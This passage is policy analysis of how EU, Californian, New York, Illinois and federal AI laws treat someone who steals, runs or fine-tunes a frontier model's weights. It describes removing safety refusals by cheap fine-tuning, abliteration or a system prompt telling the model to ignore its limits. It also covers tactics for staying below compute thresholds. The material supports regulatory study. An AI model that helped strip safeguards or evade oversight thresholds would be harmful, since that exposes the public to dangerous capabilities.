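SB 53 may reach one kind of unauthorised operator, a company that is already a frontier developer. Suppose a rival AI company trains its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer, and then steals Model M and sells access to it. The Act requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or while "deploying a new frontier model", and does not expressly limit this duty to models the developer trained. Model M is arguably new because it has never been on sale. If so, the rival would have to publish a report on the stolen model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

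It is less clear whether the safety framework must cover Model M, because the requirement applies to "the large frontier developer's frontier models". The possessive could refer to models that the company trained, owns or controls, and a thief controls Model M without owning it. Control seems the most sensible meaning, because the framework must address risks from internal use, and those risks don't depend on who holds the legal rights. This is an inference from the wording, and no court or official is known to have considered it.

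This case matters because a rival developer has the chips and staff to make good use of a stolen frontier model. Oddly, SB 53 would apply to the thief because the thief had trained a different model, so two companies that did the same thing with Model M could have different duties if only one had trained another model.

### New York and the buyer of a model

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By then she had agreed changes with the legislature, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

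The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that closely follows SB 53. As in SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the threshold is 10^26 operations.

According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original act defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training such models. The amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes, and the threshold is $500 million, the same as California's. A thief is not a large developer under either version, because both require having trained a frontier model.

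Unlike SB 53, the original Act also had a rule that if the company that trained a frontier model transferred full intellectual property rights to somebody else and kept none, the recipient became the developer. The new definitions omit this rule. The closest remaining provision requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes.

The old rule would not have covered an unauthorised operator, because a thief receives no intellectual property rights and the victim keeps all of them. If anything, the rule would have confirmed that developer status could pass only with the legal rights, not with the model file.

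Its repeal affects honest buyers more than thieves. On the literal wording, a company that bought Model M outright but had never trained a frontier model would, like the thief, not be a frontier developer in New York. The legislature replaced the whole article to align it with California's law and may never have considered this rule separately, so the repeal does not show that it deliberately made training the only route to developer status.

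Before Hochul signed the amendments, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* noted that the RAISE Act did not regulate AI deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. The amended text does not add one.

### Illinois, and a penalty for "any person"

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The act requires large developers to file disclosure statements from January 2027, and to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the three states "materially identical".

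The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, while California and New York use "has trained". This small difference in tense might help a company that trained a frontier model years ago and then left the business, but it doesn't affect someone who never trained one.

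New York and Illinois share a provision that, on first reading, could cover an unauthorised operator. In both states, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for breaking this rule applies if "any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure. "Any person" would include a thief, and "operates" would cover even someone like the fraud group, which runs Model M but doesn't offer it to anyone.

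The rest of the provision supports the opposite reading. It penalises a failure to file a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. Part of the penalty is the unpaid share of costs, which only large frontier developers owe. Neither statute defines a "large frontier model". The drafters seem to have conflated two terms they defined, "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

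New York's regulator could use its rulemaking power under the Act to adopt the broader reading, but the attempt would probably fail. The regulator might define a large frontier model by computation alone and require a disclosure from anyone who operates one in the state. However, a rule that implements a statute cannot easily impose a filing duty on one party when the statute assigns it to another, and courts tend to read penalties narrowly. Because the penalty is only $1,000 a day, the attempt also might not be worthwhile against a wealthy operator.

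Unlike SB 53, the two states' laws also define "person". The definition includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the fraud group qualifies without being a registered company. The only organisations it covers are nongovernmental, so the intelligence agency does not qualify and could not be a developer even if it had trained Model M itself.

### Copies and derivatives in SB 1047

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Goodwin describes as a stricter version of SB 53. Because the bill was stricter and expressly dealt with copies, one might expect it to have covered people who deploy stolen models. The final text used the term "covered model derivative" for, among other things, an unmodified copy of a covered model and a copy combined with other software. Model M would have been a covered model, so the file on the fraud group's servers would have been a derivative.

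However, merely holding that file would not have made someone a developer under the bill. SB 1047 defined a developer as a person who performed the initial training of a covered model or fine-tuned one on a very large scale. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations. Someone who only ran a stolen copy would have done neither.

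SB 1047 covered derivatives in order to extend the original developer's duties. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and any derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. It would also have needed the ability to shut down copies it controlled, but not a stolen copy outside its control. After a theft, the question under the bill would therefore have been what the Californian company had done to prevent the theft and limit the damage, with the thief's conduct left to other laws.

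The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". That is true for developers, but someone who runs an unmodified stolen copy has the same status under both bills.

### The federal bills

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, as part of a broader framework called the Great American AI Act. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

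The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity in interstate or foreign commerce that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. An unauthorised operator does not meet this definition because it did not train the model or initiate its training, which is also why it falls outside the state definitions.

The bill's size tests are different and fit a thief even less well. A large frontier developer must have had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A well-funded start-up with few sales could meet the lower revenue test, but the spending test measures development costs, which a thief avoids. It counts money spent on development, training, fine-tuning, modification,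 security and evaluation. It does not mention the cost of running a finished model for customers, so the chat company's spending on servers for that purpose would not bring it closer to the threshold.

The bill would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a frontier developer's use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power a government might want after a theft. Such an order would bind more people than the definition of a developer covers, including the developer's affiliates, successors and assigns, and any other person who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them.

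The list still doesn't seem to cover a thief. Successors and assigns take over from the developer by a legal transfer, which a thief has not received, and a thief doesn't act in concert with the victim. The bill has a separate paragraph on modified and derived models, but it concerns which models an order covers, not whom the order binds. The government could therefore order the Californian company to stop using Model M while the chat company went on selling it. But if a developer arranged a "leak" to a friendly company to escape a suspension, the two would be acting in concert and the order would bind both.

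Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), uses thresholds of $100 million in computation and $500 million in revenue. A thief could meet the computation threshold only if the bill counted computation someone else paid for, and few thieves would meet the revenue threshold.

A federal law could also displace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. Little would change for an unauthorised operator if Congress replaced the three state definitions of "developer", which are based on training, with a federal one that is also based on training. Displacing state laws on the *use* of AI as well would matter more, because some of those could apply to someone with a stolen model.

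### State laws on use

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has no training or revenue test. It defines a deployer as a person who deploys an AI system for use in the state. The definition does not depend on the developer's permission, so a chat company with Texan customers would qualify, but its duties would be modest. The Act mainly prohibits systems intended for particular harmful purposes, such as inciting people to crime or self-harm, or producing sexual images of children. The fraud group might not violate the Act even if it targeted Texans, because a scam email deceives its victims but does not usually encourage them to commit a crime.

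Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the legislature has since reopened, by contrast defined a deployer as a person doing business in the state who used a high-risk system, for example to help decide who got a job. A Colorado employer that used the recruitment firm's tool would have met this definition, and so would the firm if it did business there and used the tool itself. As in the EU, the theft would not have changed the firm's duties.

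Another California statute uses the word "developer" more broadly. According to the California Legislature's summary of existing law, the developer of a generative AI system or service must publish documentation about the training data before making the system available to Californians. This duty has no threshold of 10^26 operations or $500 million. If the chat company offered its service in California, it could be the developer of that service even though it is not the developer of Model M. It would then have trouble documenting the training data, because the original developer still has the records.

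### The five holders under US law

The table assumes that each holder's activities reach the states concerned.

| Holder | Does it "deploy" Model M? | Is it a frontier developer? | Possible role under other state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud group | No, it only uses the model itself | No | Probably none |
| Chat company | Yes | No | Deployer in Texas; developer of a service under California's training-data law |
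| Uploader | Yes | No | Probably none for the weights alone |
| Recruitment firm | Arguably, when customers use its tool | No | Deployer where a state regulates AI in hiring |
| Intelligence agency | No | No, and not a "person" in New York or Illinois | None |

The uploader and the chat company both deploy Model M as the frontier laws define the term, but they have no duties under those laws because the model's only frontier developer is the company that lost it.

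### Why legislators chose training and revenue

These tests are reasonable because the company that trains a model knows what data went into it, can test it before anyone else has it, and decides how well to protect the weights. Most of the duties in SB 53 would make little sense if applied to anyone else.

The tests are also fairly predictable. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, and to consider whether people can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify whether it does. A company planning a training run can estimate how much computation it will use, and it knows last year's revenue. A test that depended on how someone obtained a file would be harder to apply, because the recruitment firm, for example, may not know that its file was stolen.

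Open-weight models are another reason not to treat someone as a frontier model's developer merely for running it. Otherwise, every business that downloaded a published frontier model would have to write its own transparency report, even though the original developer had already written one. The revenue test serves a related purpose, since the California Legislature wanted to follow the most advanced systems closely "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

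But both tests are based on the assumption that only a rich company can have a frontier model, because only a rich company can train one. A company that steals a model doesn't need to be rich. Its revenue is a poor guide to how much harm it could do with Model M, even if it is a reasonable guide to whether the company can afford an auditor. The Legislature partly acknowledged this in its findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. However, the findings refer to models that those companies *develop*, not to models they take from someone else.

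The tests are much easier to justify for frameworks and reports than for orders to stop running a model. Someone who did not train a model may be unable to explain how it was made, but anyone who runs it can switch it off. Legislators could therefore keep the present definition for frameworks and reports, and write a wider one for emergency orders that includes people who knowingly run a frontier model without the developer's consent. The wider definition would not cover users of open-weight models, because the developers have consented to that use.

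The problem could be raised in California's annual review, first due by 1 January 2027. However, the department can only make recommendations, which the Legislature may ignore. The department is also instructed to ensure that "frontier developer" covers developers "who are themselves at the frontier", which points towards a narrower definition.

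## Does fine-tuning a stolen model change its holder's legal status?

Fine-tuning a stolen model usually doesn't change its holder's legal status. In both the EU and the US, someone who alters another company's model takes on the developer's role only after using an enormous amount of computation. The changes a thief is most likely to want, such as removing the model's refusals, take very little computation. Building something with the model is more likely to change the holder's status than altering its weights.

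In the EU, fine-tuning could make an unauthorised operator a provider under the AI Act. On the narrow reading of the Act, the chat company is not Model M's provider only because it did not develop the model. If it altered Model M so heavily that the result counted as a new model, it would have developed that new model itself, and the Commission could treat it as the new model's provider without relying on the purposive reading.

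### The one-third test

Recital 97 of the AI Act recognises that people may fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but the Act doesn't set conditions for when those people become providers. The European Commission proposes in Section 3.2 of its guidelines that a "downstream modifier" becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

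An unauthorised operator can be a downstream modifier. The Commission describes modifiers as actors who are distinct from the original provider and do not act on its behalf, and it does not require them to have permission. It adds in a footnote that control over the weights may help to show who made a modification. That could be hard to determine when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, but a thief clearly controls the stolen copy.

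The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training a larger model on a given amount of text takes more computation. A fixed number would cover light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much computation the original training used and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

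Many thieves would need this fallback, because they can't tell from the weights alone how much text the developer used. For Model M, the threshold based on the actual training compute is a third of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10^26 FLOP. The fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, thirty times lower. A thief who also copied the training records could therefore use much more compute to modify the model before crossing the threshold than one who took only the weights. The Commission probably wrote the fallback with developers that don't publish their figures in mind, and didn't consider theft.

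Someone who modifies a model past the threshold becomes its provider only if they also place the modified model on the EU market. The fraud group could therefore retrain all of Model M without becoming its provider, as long as it kept the result to itself.

### The arithmetic of removing safeguards

For many large language models, the Commission accepts the rule of thumb already applied to LLaMA, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments). Suppose that Model M has 5 × 10^11 parameters and that the chat company fine-tunes it on 10^7 tokens, roughly a hundred books' worth of text, to stop it refusing requests:

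6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 0.00003% of the 10^26 threshold and about 0.001% of the fallback threshold. To exceed the 10^26 threshold, the company would have to train the model on about 33 trillion tokens.

The difference in chip time is just as large. In an annex to the guidelines, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the small fine-tune takes about 17 chip-hours, while reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million. A model this large would need many chips to fit in memory, but they would finish the small fine-tune quickly.

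The formula is approximate. It applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and would overstate the computation for a model that uses only some of them. It would also overstate the computation needed to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to weights that stay fixed. In both cases the real fine-tune would use less computation than estimated, so the conclusion still holds.

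Such a small change can still make a model much more dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites several experiments in which researchers used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of language models. In its example, a developer trains its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier overrides that training. Abliteration, which edits the weights directly, may need even less computation.

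Under the definitions that Sun and colleagues propose, an adapter is part of the model because it consists of trained parameters, but a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model) is not. A chat company that instructed Model M to ignore its usual limits would therefore have changed its system without modifying the model.

A small fine-tune doesn't reduce anyone's duties either. If a court adopted the purposive reading and held that the chat company was Model M's provider, the company would keep a provider's duties even if it altered a few weights and renamed the model.

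### How much room "indicative" leaves

The Commission might still try to treat the chat company as the provider of a modified model. Its test is whether the change is significant, and the amount of computation used is only an indicator of that. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it uses a similar indicative threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and states that a model below it can qualify in exceptional cases. Section 3.2 does not mention such exceptions for modifiers, but the Commission says it will always need to assess cases individually.

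One could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, even if doing so takes little computation. A version of Model M that helps people acquire chemical weapons is more dangerous to the public than one that refuses.

But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and removing refusals mostly exposes capabilities that the model already had. Similarly, when a provider argues that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers that the model still poses the risks. If adding safeguards does not take a model out of the class, it is harder to argue that removing them creates a new model. A change in the level of risk could still be significant, since the Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as identify them.

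The Commission's explanation for the one-third line also weakens its case for departing from that line here. The Commission says the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. The removal of refusals is easy to foresee, so the original provider should ordinarily have considered it already. This reasoning is much weaker for an unreleased model, because the Californian company may never have owed the EU a risk assessment. If it didn't, the Commission would have a fair case for departing from the line.

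The Commission would also have reasons for caution. Many hobbyists publish versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed, and the same argument could make some of them providers of models with systemic risk. EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its published guidance or explain why it has not, and a company facing a fine would point out that it had used less than a millionth of the guidelines' threshold for computation. Because the guidelines call that threshold "indicative", the Commission could probably open a case against the chat company, but a court might not uphold its decision.

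### Recital 109 and the undocumented base model

Recital 109 of the Act limits the duties of a modifier who does become a provider "to that modification or fine-tuning". In Section 3.2.1 of its guidelines, the Commission applies this limit to the four general duties in Article 53. The modifier has to document only the modification, and their copyright policy and public summary have to cover only the data used for it.

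Suppose the chat company uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train Model M further and sells the modified model in Europe. It could meet all four duties because it has records of its own training. Oddly, on the purposive reading, a company that sold an unaltered copy would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen, while one that had rebuilt much of the model would only have to describe its own data.

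The limit makes sense when the original provider has already documented the base model, because the two sets of documents together cover everything. The recital gives the example of a modifier "complementing the already existing technical documentation". If the Californian company never placed Model M on the EU market, there may be no EU documentation for the modifier to complement. The Commission could argue that the limit therefore does not apply to the chat company. This reading is reasonable, especially because a recital explains a law's provisions and cannot override them, but it would leave the chat company with a duty it could not perform.

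For the safety duties, the Commission presumes in Section 3.2.2 that a model with systemic risk remains in that class after a modification large enough to make the modifier a new provider. The modifier must notify the Commission and comply with the duties for such models. The Commission does not repeat the limit from recital 109 here, and such a limit would be hard to apply because nobody can test a fine-tune separately from the weights it alters. The chat company would therefore answer for the risks of the whole modified model, including those from the stolen base model, even if nobody had to document how the Californian company trained that base model.

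None of this applies to someone who makes a small change. They are not providers of a modified model, so there are no duties for recital 109 to limit. If the base model was unreleased and the narrow reading is right, nobody is responsible under the model rules for either the base model or the change.

### Article 25 and the recruitment tool

Under Article 25, somebody else can take over as the provider of a high-risk AI system regardless of how much computation they use. This happens if they put their own name on the system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

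The recruitment firm built a new tool around the weights, so it is that tool's provider under the ordinary definition, whether or not Article 25 applies.

Article 25 would matter if the firm had instead subscribed to the chat company's service and adapted it to rank job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes almost the same case. A company licenses a general-purpose system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist. CERRE concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even if it has not altered the model's weights.

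According to the paper, it is less clear whether the purpose changes when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some HR staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If that use changed the purpose, many ordinary users would become providers.

The recruitment firm's customers could also take over its role. A staffing agency could do so by rebranding the tool and selling it under its own name, and a retailer could do so by substantially modifying it. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) did not foresee it, and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a tool for screening applicants to entry-level jobs, reconfigures it to assess existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos. CERRE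 considers this likely to be a substantial modification. If the tool contained Model M, the retailer would become responsible for a high-risk system built on stolen weights, perhaps without knowing it.

The firm might instead already have a lawful tool and replace the licensed model inside it with Model M to save money. CERRE discusses a vendor that swaps the underlying model for a newer version and concludes that the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the change. An assessment is unlikely to have anticipated a stolen replacement with no documentation. After December 2027, an older tool could also lose its exemption from the high-risk rules if the swap counted as a significant change in design.

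Removing safeguards could matter more for high-risk systems than for models. CERRE suggests that official guidance should list changes to filters and other safeguards among the changes that can affect a high-risk system's compliance. A customer who disabled the recruitment tool's protections against bias might therefore become its provider, even though the change used no training computation.

The Commission has not settled these points. On 19 May 2026, it released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. In June, CERRE described the guidance on substantial modification as still in preparation.

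### Fine-tuning under the US laws

California's SB 53 has a rule on fine-tuning that addresses the status of the model rather than the person who holds it. The 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. A fine-tuned copy of Model M is therefore still a frontier model, because the original 3 × 10^26 operations count toward its total.

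That total doesn't count as computing done by the person who fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so one could say that the chat company "has trained" a frontier model. But a frontier developer must also itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, and the company has used only 3 × 10^19.

The rule on later fine-tuning seems intended to stop a developer from splitting the training of one model into stages and counting each separately. A state lawyer might argue that the threshold expressly includes the original training run, and that anyone who builds on that run has in a sense used it. That reading stretches the wording too far, and it would make every small business that fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model a frontier developer.

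Under this rule, a frontier model can also have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, the model leaks, and a second company adds another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations. The second company would have passed the EU's one-third threshold, about 2.7 × 10^25 for this model, so it could be a provider in Europe but have no role under SB 53.

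Fine-tuning matters more when the thief is already a frontier developer, because frontier developers must publish a transparency report for substantially modified versions of existing frontier models as well as for new ones. A rival AI company that stole Model M and retrained it heavily could not easily avoid the report by arguing that the model was not new.

The enacted laws in New York and Illinois should give the same answers, because their threshold definitions match California's in substance.

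The vetoed SB 1047 addressed fine-tuning more directly. Anyone who fine-tuned a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the altered copy would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have been responsible for it rather than the person who modified it.

The table compares the lines for Model M with the small fine-tune of 3 × 10^19 operations.

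| Rule | Computation a modifier would need | Multiple of the small fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, original figure known | More than 10^26 | About 3.3 million |
| EU guidelines, original figure unknown | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 | About 110,000 |
| SB 53, and probably New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 | About 3.3 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25 | 1 million |

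The EU and Californian thresholds are the same here only because Model M's training used three times as much compute as California's threshold. For a larger model, the EU threshold would be higher, while California's would stay the same.

### Whether a lower threshold would help

High thresholds exempt many people who pose little risk. Williams and colleagues describe downstream developers as numerous and spread across the world, ranging from individuals to large corporations. They note that modifiers may lack the information needed to assess the underlying model's risks, and that regulation can burden small firms most. A hospital that trained an adapter on medical vocabulary, for example, would struggle to assess whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and describes the criterion as "primarily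 forward-looking".

The objection is that the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification changes the risk. Williams and colleagues warn that modifiers can undermine rules on original developers by improving a model's capabilities or compromising its safety features. They mainly favour requiring original developers to reduce these risks, for example by restricting which modifications customers can make. They would consider direct duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

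Theft is a strong example of that remaining risk. A developer can restrict fine-tuning through its own service but not on a stolen copy, so its main defences are preventing theft and making the safeguards harder to remove. Williams and colleagues' fallback option, a direct duty, therefore fits theft better than their preferred one, although a thief may ignore that duty too.

Companies may also arrange their work to stay below a legal threshold. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They suggest that developers could distill large models into smaller ones to stay under the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, or spread training across so many machines that the computation would be hard to measure. Companies that use high-risk systems could adjust prompts instead of weights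 and argue that they had not made a substantial modification. These are mostly predictions, because the law was still new and Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of it.

The one-third test seems open to a similar tactic. Two companies could modify a stolen model in turn, each using a quarter of the original computation, and the guidelines do not explain whether to add the two amounts together. But someone who only wants to remove a model's refusals doesn't need any of these tactics, because that takes far less computation than the threshold.

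Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a threshold based on computation cannot distinguish between two people who use the same amount for different purposes. To cover the small fine-tune of Model M, the Commission would have to lower it from one third to less than one ten-millionth. That would also cover the hospital's adapter if the hospital used a similar amount of text.

Fine-tuning might change the holder's legal status under a test of the model's behaviour. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) compare two approaches to deciding whether a modified model counts as new. The first directly measures changes in the model's capability profile or in its answers to individual questions. The second uses proxies, such as the computation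 and data used for fine-tuning. The European Commission (2025) says the series containing this study informed its guidelines, which use the second approach.

Comparing individual answers should reveal that a model now helps with requests it used to refuse, a change that might barely appear in a capability profile. Either method would take more work than estimating computation, and a regulator would need access to both versions of the model. If the original was unreleased, the regulator might have to ask the victim of the theft for a copy.

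## Is the original developer still responsible for the stolen copy?

The original developer keeps some legal duties after a theft, but they mostly concern how well it protected the weights and how quickly it told the authorities. Neither the AI Act nor the US frontier laws make it responsible for everything the thief does with the copy. In the EU, a developer that never put the model on the market may not have even those duties.

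### What Article 55 requires before a theft

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 lists model theft and accidental leaks among the dangers to consider, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". The most detailed official guide is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply.

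Each signatory sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the kinds of attacker its defences must stop. These include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may do later. The Code does not list foreign intelligence services separately, so each developer initially decides for itself whether to expect them, though the developer of a model as large as Model M would struggle to argue that it didn't.

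An appendix to the Code lists the defences, which include keeping a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, setting alerts for copying to devices the company doesn't manage, encrypting the stored file and limiting how many people have access. The company also checks the backgrounds of its own employees and contractors, although this would not have stopped the Miqu leak, which came from a customer's employee. The company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

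A successful theft does not prove that the company broke these rules, because the Code requires it to reduce the risk of theft to an acceptable level, not to zero. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The security commitment lasts until the weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The Code doesn't specify who has to publish them, so a literal reading would release the Californian company from the commitment on the day the uploader posted Model M. This is somewhat reasonable, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves little. But the Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one the public can download, so the same upload could release every competitor with a weaker model. The Commission could reply that signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and that a thief's upload should not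 count. If the thief keeps the file private, as the fraud group does, the company must keep protecting its own copies.

### Reporting a theft in the EU

Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents. The European Commission considers in its guidelines that this duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration (unauthorised copying out) of a model's parameters. The provider would have to report such a theft even if it had harmed nobody.

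The Code gives signatories five days to report such a breach after they become aware of their model's involvement. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of fundamental rights. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. It is unclear whether a theft is resolved once the company fixes the security flaw, which would end the updates soon, or only once nobody is still using a copy, in which case they may never stop.

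The other deadlines could apply to harm that the stolen copy causes later, because they depend on whether the company's model was directly or indirectly involved, and an unaltered copy is still the same model. If the chat company's service contributed to a death in Europe, the Californian company might have ten days to report it after learning that Model M was involved. The Californian company would have no records from the service, but the Code requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to report what they know. The European Commission included a recital that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reassure a company that fears a fine for weak security.

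### A model that never reached the EU market

These duties apply to the Californian company only if it is Model M's provider, which requires having placed the model on the EU market. If it kept the model to itself, Article 55 probably does not bind it. It would then have no duty under the Act to tell the AI Office about the theft, even though Model M is far above the systemic-risk threshold.

The guidelines complicate this answer, because the European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and that the provider must manage systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. A company may also have to notify the Commission before it finishes training if it can foresee that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. However, these passages seem to concern companies that intend to sell in Europe, because the guidelines elsewhere refer to training a model "with a view to placing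 it on the market".

If a thief stole Model M three months before its planned European launch, the Commission could argue that the company already had a duty to protect the model adequately. The company would reply that a developer becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market. If it cancelled the launch because of the theft, it would never have become a provider.

The Commission could also base its argument on internal use. A model can count as placed on the market when it is used in internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU or are essential to a product or service for others. If the Californian company used Model M internally to decide which European customers to ban, it could be the model's provider even if it never offered the model to anyone.

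### Injury as a condition in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, not by selling it. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act sets no minimum level of security, so after a theft the Attorney General would have to ask whether the company had followed its own framework. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation, which gives a cautious company some reason to commit to little in the framework.

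The exfiltration of weights is a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Late amendments added this condition, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If the Californian company discovers in March that someone has copied Model M, and the copy first contributes to an injury in September, the company has no theft incident to report for six months. It then has 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. But it can't monitor the stolen copy, so it may never learn about the injury or connect it to the theft.

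A developer has only 24 hours to report a critical safety incident if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On the literal wording, the theft of a model is not a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so the shorter deadline could apply to a theft only when there was a risk of further injuries, even if the stolen model was dangerous.

Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is also reportable, and can include more than $1 billion of property damage even if no one is injured. The company might have to report a cyberattack on that scale if the stolen copy carried it out without meaningful human supervision and the company's careless storage materially contributed to it.

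SB 53 defines an incident more broadly for whistleblowers, so exfiltration also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. This affects which employees the Act protects, because it covers those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. A security engineer could therefore tell the Attorney General that the company was ignoring its published security practices, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. The broader definition does not create a duty to report.

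New York's original RAISE Act was closer to the EU's approach. According to JD Supra, a safety incident could include the compromise or release of weights if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final Act instead requires death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

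| Rule | Is a theft reportable if it has injured nobody? | Deadline for a reportable theft |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines and Code of Practice | Yes, if the breach is serious | 5 days for signatories |
| California, SB 53 | Generally no | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |
| New York, original RAISE Act (replaced) | Yes, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
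| New York, from January 2027 | Generally no | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |

Illinois uses the same threshold definitions as the other two states, but it may not share their requirement of an injury. A developer there should not assume that it can wait for an injury.

Without some condition, a company would have to report every employee who opened a folder of weights without permission, because California's definition also covers unauthorised *access*. But New York's original test of increased risk could have excluded trivial cases without requiring an injury. The injury condition is also hard to reconcile with the California legislature's finding that reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

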